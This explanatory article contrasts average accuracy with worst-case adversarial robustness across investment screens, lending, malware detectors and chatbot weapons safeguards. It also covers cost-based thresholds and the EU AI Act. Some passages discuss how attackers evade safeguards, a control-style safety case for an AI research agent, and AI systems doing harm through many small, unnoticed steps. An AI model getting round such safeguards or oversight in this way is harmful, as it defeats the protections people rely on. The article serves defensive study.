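# Average accuracy and worst-case reliability in classifiers: how much error investment screening and security can tolerate

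## What average accuracy and worst-case reliability measure

A classifier is a procedure, now usually a program trained on examples, that assigns inputs to classes. It might sort mail into spam and legitimate mail, or loans into those that will default and those that will not. Its average-case performance is how often it is right on the inputs that come up in ordinary use. Its worst-case robustness is how accurate it remains when someone chooses the inputs, within stated limits, to make it err. The same classifier can do very well by one standard and fail completely by the other, so the right standard depends on what the classifier is for.

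Investment screening can tolerate far more error than security classification. An investment screen is a classifier or ranking that helps someone choose which securities, startups or loans to fund. (Government review of foreign investment has the same name but is a different activity.) An investor can be wrong about a large share of these choices and still make money, because gains elsewhere in the portfolio can outweigh the losses. A security classifier has to stop people who are trying to get past it, and a single mistake can defeat it if an attacker can repeat it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing classifiers against attack, mentions malware detectors, spam filters and ad-blockers as targets.

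### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most classifiers first compute a score that is higher the more a case resembles what the classifier is meant to find. The cases it is meant to find are called positives, which are good investments in investment screening and attacks or harmful requests in security. The operator sets a threshold, and the classifier flags every case that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more positives but also flags more negatives, so the best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

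Suppose 1,000 cases arrive, 100 of them positive, and the classifier flags 125.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 80 true positives | 20 false negatives | 100 |
| Negative cases | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of positives before any screening, is 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of positives that the classifier flags, here 80%. Accuracy is the share of all cases, positive and negative, that the classifier labels correctly, here 93.5%. That is only 3.5 percentage points higher than the accuracy of a classifier that flagged nothing. Predictive power is the improvement over chance or over the base rate. The classifier in the table does well by that measure, since a flagged case is more than six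 times as likely to be positive as a case picked at random.

Precision changes with the base rate even when the classifier stays the same. A classifier that catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives has a precision of about 94% when half the cases are positive, but about 14% when one in a hundred is. Published results therefore depend on the mix of positives and negatives in the test data. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) built *LAMDA*, a collection of about a million Android apps for studying malware detection. They aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps to expose models to a wider range of malware, whereas some earlier work had used nine benign apps for each malicious one. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) keep malware at about 10% of their data and warn that unrealistic ratios can substantially inflate performance.

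### Natural error and robust error

The two standards have exact counterparts in a pair of error rates, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write side by side. Natural error is the probability of a mistake on a randomly drawn input:

R_nat(f) = E [ 1{ f(X)·Y ≤ 0 } ], with (X, Y) ∼ D

Robust error is the probability that some permitted change to the input causes a mistake:

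R_rob(f) = E [ 1{ there is an X′ in B(X, ε) with f(X′)·Y ≤ 0 } ], with (X, Y) ∼ D

X is the input and Y is its true class, written +1 for a positive and −1 for a negative. The function f gives the score, with the threshold at zero. The product f(X)·Y is above zero when the score and class have the same sign, so a product at or below zero is a mistake. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. E is the average over pairs (X, Y) drawn from D, the distribution of cases in ordinary use. B(X, ε) is the set of inputs within distance ε of X and represents the changes an attacker may make.

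Natural error counts a case as a failure only if the classifier gets the original input wrong, whereas robust error counts it as a failure if the classifier gets any input within ε of the original wrong. Those inputs include the original itself, so robust error can never be lower than natural error, and the two are equal when ε is zero. The gap between them, which Zhang and colleagues call the boundary error, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its classification changes.

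Suppose the scores of positive cases are normally distributed around +2 and those of negative cases around −2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. A positive case is misclassified only if its score falls more than two standard deviations below the mean, which happens about 2.3% of the time. Negative cases are misclassified at the same rate, so natural error is about 2.3%. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) analyses a general version of this example.

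If an attacker can shift any score by up to 1, they can push every correctly classified positive case that scored between 0 and 1 across the threshold. About 15.9% of scores are at least one standard deviation below their centre, which is low enough to be vulnerable. This robust error rate is nearly seven times the natural error rate for the same classifier on the same data. If the attacker could shift scores by 2, half of all cases would fail, and with a shift of 3, 84% would.

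A robust error therefore means little without the limits that go with it. Security researchers put those limits in a threat model, which states what attackers know, what they can change and what resources they have. The effect of an attack also depends on which cases the attacker controls. Malware writers want their files to pass as harmless, and hardly anyone wants a harmless file to be flagged as malware. If only the positives shift in the bell-curve example, and the base rate is 10%, the overall error rises from 2.3% to 3.6%, while the share of attacks that get through rises from 2.3% to 15.9%. Anyone watching only the overall error would see little cause for alarm. Robust error is also an average over starting cases, so an attacker who can choose which malicious file to start with may do better than it suggests.

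The formula also assumes that a permitted change leaves the true class unchanged. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which this assumption fails. Inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, cut into strips of width ε that alternate between negative and positive. A classifier that gets every point right has a natural error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because a step of ε or less always reaches a neighbouring strip. The neighbouring strip belongs to the other class, so the classifier is right to change its answer there. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) distinguishes two definitions of robustness. "Constant-in-the-ball" robustness requires the classification to stay the same throughout the neighbourhood of an input. "Exact-in-the-ball" robustness requires it to be correct at every point there, which gives the perfect classifier in the strip example a robust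 error of zero. In malware detection, the assumption means that the altered program must still do its harm, which may not be easy to check.

### From how common to whether anyone can find it

A tester can estimate natural error by drawing a few hundred or a few thousand cases and counting the mistakes. Carlini and colleagues point out that this does not work for the worst case. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing even one failure, so the tester can hardly tell it from a system that never fails. The difference would be too small to matter to a lender with many similar-sized loans, but an attacker who finds the failing input can submit it repeatedly. Worst-case reliability therefore depends on whether a bad input exists and whether somebody can find it, rather than on how common bad inputs are.

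Computing the true worst case is usually intractable, so testers search for failures and report what they find. This gives only a lower bound on robust error, because the search may miss failures. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a detector of harmful text for which carefully chosen additions can push true robustness far below the measured figure, although current searches do not reliably find them. The paper cautions that worst-case robustness alone does not determine whether a defence is useful, since that also depends on realistic attacks and on false positive and false negative rates.

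A good average does not guarantee worst-case reliability. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, lists the belief that average robustness approximates worst-case safety among eight assumptions that the work it covers relies on but never explicitly validates. It cites results in which worst-case robustness fell below random guessing while the averages improved.

Part of the reason may be where the errors occur. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied a controlled image task with training that approximated unlimited data. Ordinary test errors clustered near the true boundary between the classes, on images that people also find harder. Adversarial errors, which are found by searching for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers limited the search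 to images that the task could actually produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. In the bell-curve example, the vulnerable cases are those with scores near the threshold. In a real classifier, scores may not identify the vulnerable cases, and ordinary mistakes don't reliably show where an attacker will succeed.

### Noise, drift and deliberate choice

Random noise, change in the data over time and deliberate choice of inputs all make a classifier do worse than it did in its first test, but they do so in different ways and require different evidence. People often confuse them because all three worsen performance.

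Noise does not depend on the classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a test using photographs damaged in 15 ways, such as blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. The paper treats accuracy on these images as average-case performance, in contrast to performance under small changes tailored to the classifier. In the bell-curve example, a shift drawn at random between −1 and +1 raises the error from 2.3% to about 4.1%, while a shift chosen to cause errors raises it to 15.9%.

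With images the gap is far wider. Robey and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained classifier on a standard set of small photographs, using random changes and changes chosen to cause errors, both with the same maximum size. It was right on 94.4% of the unaltered images, 91.3% of the randomly altered ones and 1.3% of the attacked ones. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for another ordinary classifier. Its accuracy was 94.85% on unaltered images, 97.64% under small random changes to images it had already got right, and 0.0% under the strongest attacks.

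Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain the gap geometrically. Each of these small photographs consists of 3,072 numbers. Random noise spreads over thousands of directions, most of which hardly affect the classification, while an attacker can put the whole change into the direction that affects it most. Consider a linear classifier, which has a flat boundary, that errs on 1% of noisy copies of an image. At one particular noise strength, a typical noisy copy lies at a distance of 5.54 from the original, while the nearest error lies at 0.23, more than 20 times closer. Ford and colleagues found that trained neural networks roughly follow this pattern, even though their boundaries are not flat. So even a small error rate in noise suggests that an attacker could find an error close to the original image.

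Concept drift is a change over time in the distribution D, often between training and use. Haque and colleagues trained malware detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. One of the best missed 1.7% of the malware in held-out months from those years, an average of 50.5% in 2016–17 and 64.1% in 2018–25, with wide swings from year to year. Its false-positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3% over the same span, so an operator who heard only about false alarms would have thought the detector was improving. In the bell-curve example, drift would move a whole curve. If the positives came to centre on +1, the classifier would miss 15.9% of them, the same share as under the attack. Unlike the attack, which no sample collected beforehand would reveal, the drift would show up in a fresh random sample.

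Drift and attack are hard to separate in malware, because malware writers keep changing their code to evade detection. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, cites evidence that they often submit early versions of their malware to public detection tools. However, remedies for one problem do not work well for the other. McFadden and colleagues found that retraining a hardened detector on fresh samples restored its performance on newer malware but weakened its resistance to evasion.

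Image classifiers show the same separation. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes, including noise and attacks, carried over little or not at all to natural variation between datasets. Models hardened against attack handled the slight differences between neighbouring video frames better than their ordinary accuracy predicted, but on average they were still less accurate on those frames than comparable unhardened models. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports that hardening against attack can reduce robustness to shifts in the data, though it helps in some regimes. Hardening can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

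### How much of the neighbourhood fails

The fraction of nearby inputs that the classifier gets wrong is an intermediate measure between the average over all inputs and the single worst neighbour. In the bell-curve example, suppose one positive case scores 0.5, another scores 0.95, and random shifts range from −1 to +1. A quarter of the shifts push the first case over the threshold, but only 2.5% push the second over it. Robust error counts both cases equally as failures.

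*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines average-case robustness as the share of points near an input that receive the same verdict as the input. It is measured separately for each input, so it differs from average performance over the whole population. It reflects agreement with the classifier's own verdict, so an input can score highly even when that verdict is wrong.

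Han and colleagues recommend the measure for understanding and debugging a model, and the worst-case measure for security. It identifies fragile cases, which in their image data tended to show an object in much the same colour as its background. It also shows whether a model is more stable on some classes than on others. One classifier, for example, was much more stable on frogs than on airplanes. An investor could similarly use it to find loan applications whose verdict flips when the reported income changes slightly, and give them a second review. Plain sampling needs around 10,000 noisy copies per image, so they derive approximate formulas that need few copies or none.

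If 1% of the neighbourhood fails, an attacker who tries random changes needs about 100 attempts on average. A methodical attacker needs fewer, but how many fewer cannot be worked out from the fraction that fails. Robey and colleagues count an image as a failure only if more than a set share of its random changes cause a mistake. With that share set at 1%, 79.2% of the images passed with the ordinary classifier and 88.6% with one they had trained for this measure. Under deliberate attack, the specially trained classifier classified 0.7% of the images correctly.

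## Deciding which standard a task calls for

Four questions settle most cases before anyone runs a test:

1. Who chooses the inputs?
2. How large is the worst loss from one error, compared with everything at stake?
3. How soon does the operator see an error and correct it?
4. Can someone who has found an error repeat it at will?

Average-case performance is the right standard when nobody designs inputs to cause mistakes, no single mistake matters much and the operator can learn from mistakes. The argument for worst-case robustness gets stronger as these conditions fail, and one failed condition can be enough to justify that standard. The table applies these conditions to five tasks. In the table, account recovery is the procedure that lets people back into an account after they lose their password, and the chatbot safeguard is a classifier that blocks requests for help with weapons that could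 kill many people.

| Task | Who chooses the inputs? | Worst loss from one error | When errors come to light | Repeatable at will? | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock ranking | Mostly nobody; the data come from the market | One position | Days to months | Rarely | Average-case |
| Startup selection | Founders who want funding | The stake, or the gain from a company passed over | Years | Rarely | Average-case |
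| Consumer loans | Applicants, mostly honest | One loan | Months to years; never for refused applicants | By fraudsters | Average-case for credit risk, worst-case for fraud |
| Account recovery | Owners and thieves | Everything in one account | When the owner notices | Yes, on other accounts | Worst-case |
| Chatbot safeguard against weapons queries | Whoever is asking | Help towards a mass killing | Perhaps never, or too late | Yes, and others can copy it | Worst-case |

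These are judgements about typical cases. A fund that holds only one stock, for example, can lose much more from one error than a fund that holds two hundred.

### Who chooses the inputs, and who moves first

Loan applicants, founders and account thieves all choose what they submit. The important difference is whether they design it to cause a mistake. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example by the attacker's intention, not by any property of the input. An honest applicant with an unusual job and a fraudster with an invented one could submit identical forms and get the same wrong verdict. But the honest applicant probably applies once, while the fraudster can try again under another name.

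Attackers also differ in how much freedom they have. Gilmer and colleagues describe a range. The most restricted attacker receives a randomly drawn example and may change it only in ways that no human could detect, while the least restricted may submit anything. Many real attackers fall in between. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get that particular match past a copyright detector, but can crop the picture or film it off a television screen because the viewers don't mind. A malware writer can submit any program that still does the intended harm.

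Robust error measures how often a classifier fails when an attacker can make small changes to a randomly drawn case, so it fits only attackers who are tightly limited in what they can change. A person who wants weapons instructions from a chatbot can start from any wording and change all of it, so a low robust error under small edits would be weak evidence that the safeguard works.

The attacker's choice of starting point matters too. Gilmer and colleagues cite earlier work on spam that distinguished spammers who want to deliver one particular message from those who will settle for any. Similarly, an account thief may want one person's account or any account they can get into. A thief with no particular victim needs only the weakest of millions of accounts, so it does not help much that most would withstand an attack.

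The choice of standard also depends on whether attackers settle on a method before or after the defender builds the classifier. If they settle on it before, their inputs form an ordinary distribution, and the defender can collect samples, train on them and measure the error rate. If attackers can study the finished classifier, or query it and see its answers, they can choose inputs that exploit its weaknesses, and no sample collected beforehand represents those inputs. Security classifiers usually face this harder case from the day of release. Attackers and defenders then keep adapting to each other, and a defender who retrains quickly regains some of the advantage of moving last. The damage in the meantime depends on how much harm each error does and how long the correction takes.

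### Low-stakes decisions

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their operators intend), defined a low-stakes setting in 2021 as one where people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a low-stakes setting as one where a small number of decisions can cause only a small amount of damage.

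Average performance is enough in such a setting because the operator can train the system on the cases that arise, without having to foresee every difficult one. When the inputs change, the system does badly until the operator retrains it on the new cases. The mistakes made in the meantime are tolerable by assumption. Without retraining, errors can increase, as they did for Haque and colleagues' malware detectors.

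Christiano also gives the definition a mathematical form. The goal is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that always acts as intended, within

O(ρk√T)

Here T is the number of decisions, and ρ is the most any one decision can change the final outcome. The delay k is the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a given one. The O means the formula omits constant factors.

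The argument starts by splitting the total shortfall into single decisions. Let y[t] be the decision that the system makes at step t, and y\*[t] the decision that the ideal system would make. Let U[t](y) be the expected value of the final outcome if the decision at step t is y and every later decision is ideal. The loss from the decision at step t is then U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]), which is at most ρ. Making decision y[t] and acting ideally from then on is the same as reaching step t+1 and making the ideal decision there, so U[t+1](y\*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t]). When the single-step losses are added up, everything between the first term and the last cancels:

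U[0](y\*[0]) − U[T](y[T]) = Σ ( U[t](y\*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) )

The left side is the value of making ideal decisions throughout, minus the value of the decisions actually made. A system that does well on individual decisions, on average, therefore does well overall, even if its decisions have long chains of consequences.

The square root comes from online learning, the theory of models that keep training while in use. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the model after each case by a small amount set by the step size η. With no extra delay, the total excess loss over T decisions is at most about A/η + BηT, where A reflects how far the first model is from the best one and B reflects how strongly a single case can affect the model. The first term is large when η is small, because the model improves slowly, and the second is large when η is large, because the model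 keeps overshooting. The bound is smallest at η = √(A/(BT)), where it equals 2√(ABT). Since this grows with the square root of T, the bound on the average excess loss per decision shrinks as T grows.

### Working the bound

With ρ = 1, k = 100 and T = 1,000,000, the bound is 1 × 100 × 1,000 = 100,000. If every decision went as badly as possible, the loss would be 1,000,000, so the bound limits the average shortfall to a tenth of the worst possible. After 100 million decisions, the limit would be a hundredth. These figures are rough because the bound leaves out constants, but the limit on the average shortfall does fall as the number of decisions grows.

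The bound overstates the effect of delay. According to the textbook *Online Learning* (2019), the best achievable guarantee under a constant delay of τ grows as √(τT), at least for the well-behaved losses the theory covers. With a delay of 100 and a million decisions, this guarantee is 10,000 instead of 100,000, again ignoring constants.

If one decision can destroy everything, so that ρ = 1,000,000, Christiano's bound becomes 100 billion, or 100,000 times the total at stake. The textbook's version is still 10 billion. Neither bound is useful to the operator, and faster retraining can't fix this, because even with k = 1 and a single decision, the bound equals the entire amount at stake. Christiano therefore calls the bound meaningful only when ρk, the damage that can occur before retraining, is small compared with the total.

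The delay k is measured in decisions, not days. A lender that makes 1,000 loans a day and waits a year to see who defaults has a k of 365,000, and it has made all those loans by the time it learns the first results. A lender with a new model can keep ρk down by starting with fewer or smaller loans.

Startup investors have the opposite problem, since they make few decisions and wait even longer for the results. A fund that makes 20 investments a year and learns how they turned out after seven years has k = 140. Christiano's bound is lower than the trivial limit ρT only when T exceeds k², which here means 19,600 investments, or 980 years. Under the textbook's version, the average shortfall would fall to a tenth of ρ after 14,000 investments, or 700 years. The fund can train its screen on other people's past investments, but then it has to assume that the future will resemble the past. Average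 performance is still a sensible standard for the fund because it spreads its money over many companies, but it can't count on correcting its mistakes in time.

For startups, ρ also includes missed gains, because it measures the difference between the best and worst possible decisions. Passing over a company that would have returned a hundred times the investment costs far more than funding one that fails.

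### Neural networks and imperfect feedback

The √T guarantee requires convex losses. A convex loss is shaped roughly like a single bowl, so a model that keeps moving downhill reaches the bottom. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and Christiano concedes that such a bound is hard to prove for them. He replies that when training fails to find the best possible network, this limits the well-behaved system as well as the badly behaved one, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training could have found. He considers the argument for a bound relative to that model heuristic but apparently valid. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why a well-behaved model is not much harder to find than a badly behaved one. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with the theory, and he said he would revise his view if other experiments were not.

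This reply is more convincing for choosing between two networks than for deciding whether to use one at all. A lender who replaces loan officers with a network wants to know whether it does as well as they did. If the officers were better than any model the training could find, a network that falls only slightly short of the best learnable model will still do worse than they did.

The argument also assumes that the operator can score every decision correctly. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can compute the true values, partly because some outcomes are known only years later, and he settles for doing well in expectation. Lenders face a harder problem. A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so a screen can reject good borrowers for years without producing any evidence of the mistake.

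### When a single failure is a catastrophe

The opposite case is high-stakes reliability, which Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, define as "avoiding even a single catastrophic failure while in deployment". For a system that turns inputs x into outputs y, they measure average performance with a score, R = E[r(x, y)], and use a separate yes-or-no test, c(x, y), for whether an output is a catastrophe. They tried the idea on a filter for keeping injuries out of machine-written stories, with an injury standing in for the catastrophe.

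Ziegler and colleagues note that the two measures could be combined by having r assign catastrophes a very negative value, which in Christiano's terms would mean a very large ρ. They keep the measures separate because ordinary training works well on an average score, while methods that search for rare failures can focus on the simpler yes-or-no test. They also assume that the test is too slow or expensive to run on every output once the system is in use. Otherwise, the operator could block every output that failed it.

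In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview, Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing the alignment problem into two parts. The first is giving a system accurate feedback, and the second is making it get things right every time, or very nearly, once constant checking becomes too expensive. Asked how low the risk of catastrophe must be, Ziegler says very low but gives no number, and he allows more room for failures that people can recover from. He contrasts this with academic tests on images altered to fool a classifier, where accuracy of around 50% might be typical.

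When a single failure matters, a safeguard needs a very low failure rate. Suppose it randomly lets through one in a million dangerous requests. Over a million such requests, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 100 million. In a low-stakes setting, making more decisions reduces the average shortfall, but here each additional decision raises the chance of the one failure that matters. These figures also hold only if failures occur at random, and an attacker would cause them deliberately.

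Retraining also helps less. Some failures never come up in training because they depend on unfamiliar inputs, take an adversary to find, or are too rare. When one occurs in use, it may do harm before retraining can correct it. Buhl and colleagues likewise limit their argument from continuous training to low-stakes settings. They write that in high-stakes settings, a developer would need other guarantees that the system will behave in use as it did in training.

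### Where low stakes become high

Christiano himself points out that small decisions can add up to great harm. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. AI systems could still do huge damage there if people could not understand the purpose of each piece. Retraining protects against gradual decline only if somebody recognises the individual decisions as bad. A lending model that slightly underestimates one group of borrowers could do a lot of harm over a million decisions without any single mistake that a reviewer would notice.

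Borrowing can change which standard an investor needs. Someone who spreads $100 of their own money equally over 100 stocks loses 1% if one of the companies collapses. If they borrow another $400 and again buy 100 equal positions, one collapse costs them 5% of their own money, and a 20% fall across the portfolio wipes out all of it. If they put all $500 in one stock, a 20% fall in that stock is enough to do the same. An investor can therefore turn a low-stakes task into a high-stakes one by changing the size of the bets, even if the classifier and its error rate stay the same.

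A total loss also ends the sequence of decisions, so an investor who is wiped out loses the original money and every later gain they could have made with it. The bound's definition of ρ accounts for this because U[t] includes everything that would have followed. Holding 100 positions does not help much if they all depend on the same assumption about interest rates, because they are then in effect one large decision.

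An attacker does not always make a setting high-stakes, however. A spam message that gets through wastes a few seconds of its reader's time. If the spammer repeats the trick, the damage before the next retraining is at most ρk, which may be tolerable if the operator retrains every day. The convex version of the bound holds even when an adversary picks the cases, because it compares the model with the best fixed model for the cases that came up. But if no fixed model resists the attack, doing nearly as well as the best one is of little use.

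Account recovery can tolerate less error than spam filtering because each mistake does more harm and a thief with a script may try thousands of accounts before the first victim complains. The average error rate from before the attack is a poor guide to that period, so the operator should plan for losses closer to ρk. For the weapons safeguard, even ρ alone may be unacceptable.

An operator can sometimes deliberately lower the stakes. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre, which limits how many harmful actions can build on one another. The paper gets a stricter check. AI systems debate several times whether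 it is sound, and the company uses it only if it passes every time.

The developer has to defend four claims, one of which is that this setting can tolerate some errors. Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as if a competent adversary had chosen it, rather than as random or harmless, and consider how many bad actions it would take to cause an unacceptable outcome. Investors could test their own limits on borrowing and position size in the same way, by asking how many of the screen's picks would have to fail together to ruin them.

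### What the EU AI Act requires

Stakes also depend on whose losses count. For a bank, a wrongly refused mortgage is one error among thousands, but for the applicant it may decide where they live. The EU's 2024 AI Act largely reflects the applicant's side, listing AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. *Essential Services Spotlight*, a note by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the draft guidelines for that list, describes an approach that reserves the Act's high-risk duties for uses where the risk to fundamental rights is most acute.

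The legal classification differs from a ranking by financial or security risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives consumer credit and mortgage scores as examples of what the credit entry covers, even when a credit agency produces the score and another company makes the decision. Systems that value collateral, or monitor a bank's exposure after it has granted a loan, fall outside the entry. So do systems used only to decide whether to lend clients money against their securities for trading, although such borrowing can turn a low-stakes investment into a high-stakes one. McCann FitzGerald also points to an exception for fraud detection. A bank's credit model can therefore be high-risk in law while its fraud detector, which faces more determined adversaries, is not high-risk under the same entry. The entry also doesn't cover a screen that ranks shares or startups, because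 it doesn't assess an individual's creditworthiness.

For systems on the list, Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets no numerical threshold. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for instance through backups. If it keeps learning in use, the provider must address feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later decisions.

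The Act covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity, requiring the system to resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, protections must include measures against training-data tampering and adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make a model err. Researchers usually treat resistance to adversarial examples as a form of robustness, so someone who reads only the Act's robustness paragraph could miss this worst-case requirement.

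The Act thus covers both standards, but Article 15 does not specify what error rate is acceptable in a lender's model or how strong an attack the model must withstand. It directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and in the separate ones for general-purpose models in Article 55.

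These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays to technical standards and national supervisory authorities. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date for credit assessment and the other stand-alone uses on the list as 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

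The amendment does not change the wording of Article 15, but it lets systems that meet certain conditions under the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. A credit model in use before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Some lenders may therefore be able to keep using an existing model for years without meeting Article 15.

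## Setting the decision threshold from the costs of error

When average performance is the right standard, the operator must still choose a threshold, and the best choice depends on the cost of each kind of error. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, starts from the principle of estimating the probability of each class and then making the decision with the lowest expected cost. For a binary classifier, this gives a formula for the threshold.

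### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a case is positive, C(FP) the cost of a false positive and C(FN) the cost of a false negative. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the case is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C(FP). Leaving it unflagged is a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost of that is p × C(FN). Flagging is cheaper when

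(1 − p) × C(FP) < p × C(FN)

Collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

flag when p > C(FP) / (C(FP) + C(FN))

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 50%, which Elkan notes standard learning algorithms use implicitly. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%, and the operator should flag many cases that are probably negative. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

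Correct decisions often have costs or benefits too, so each error cost in the formula should be the difference between the wrong decision and the right one for the same case. In Elkan's card example, approving a fraudulent payment of x dollars loses the bank x, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of x. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. A false positive (refusing a legitimate payment) costs 20 + 0.02x, and a false negative (approving a fraudulent one) costs x + 20. The bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%.

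### A startup, a loan and a harmful request

Suppose a startup investor loses a stake of 1 unit by funding a company that fails, and misses a gain of 30 units by passing over one that succeeds. Funding is then profitable on average when the chance of success is above 1/31, or about 3.2%. An investor who funds companies with a 5% chance of success will be wrong 19 times out of 20 on average, but the expected profit per stake is still 0.05 × 30 − 0.95 × 1 = 0.55 units.

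This calculation assumes that the investor can afford to fund every company above the threshold. A fund with money for only 20 should choose the 20 most promising, which may put its real cutoff well above 3.2%. The calculation also ignores risk. If each of the 20 has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 36%. An investor who could not survive that loss would have to make more and smaller investments.

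Lending reverses the costs. The German credit dataset that Elkan discusses assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults and 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid. With those costs, lending has a lower expected cost than refusing only if the chance of repayment is above 5/6, or about 83%.

Elkan criticises that table because it measures costs from different baselines. It charges the bank 1 for refusing a good customer and nothing for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash is the same after either refusal. Suppose the bank lends to one good and one bad customer, and refuses one of each. Its assets fall by 4. If it had made four loans that were all repaid, its assets would have risen by 4, a difference of 8. The table puts the costs at 6 and 0, a difference of 6. A bank that used the table to forecast its profits would therefore get them wrong, but the 83% threshold is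 still correct, because the table has the right difference between lending and refusing for each type of customer.

Suppose that, for a chatbot safeguard, letting a harmful request through is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Blocking a request is then the better choice when its chance of being harmful is above 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The operator should block a request that has a one in 5,000 chance of being harmful, even though 4,999 out of 5,000 such requests are harmless.

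### What the rule assumes

The rule requires calibrated probabilities, known costs and a stable population. A classifier is calibrated if about 3% of the cases it scores at 3% are positive, and so on for every other score. Many classifiers are not calibrated. According to Elkan, naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features of a case as independent, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but usually rank cases in the right order. An operator can still use such a classifier by trying different cutoffs on past cases and choosing the one with the lowest total cost.

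Checking whether a score is accurate is much easier near 3.2% than near 0.01%. Among 100,000 requests that a safeguard scores at exactly 0.01%, about 10 will be harmful if the score is right and about 20 if the true probability is twice as high. Someone would have to label all 100,000 requests to find out which is true, and even then chance could hide the difference.

The costs are often guesses. If the gain from a successful startup is 15 instead of 30, the threshold rises from 3.2% to 6.25%. If answering a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one, instead of 10,000 times, the threshold rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. Costs can also differ from case to case, as they do for card payments. Elkan's note *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) describes work with Zadrozny in which the model must estimate both the cost and the probability for each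 new case.

Elkan gives a correction for using a classifier on a population whose base rate differs from that of its training data. The corrected odds, where odds are p / (1 − p), are the classifier's odds multiplied by the odds of the new base rate and divided by the odds of the old one. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives gives a case a 90% chance of being positive, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of cases in use are positive, the corrected odds are 9 × (1/99) = 1/11, or a probability of 8.3%. The correction assumes that only the proportion of positives has changed, and that each class still looks as it did in the training data.

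Some practitioners instead account for the costs by changing the balance of positive and negative examples in the training data. To move the threshold from 50% to 3.2%, they would keep one negative example in 30. Elkan proves that this is the right proportion but recommends against the method for Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, because changing the balance has little effect on what these classifiers learn. He advises training on the original data and applying the threshold to the estimated probabilities.

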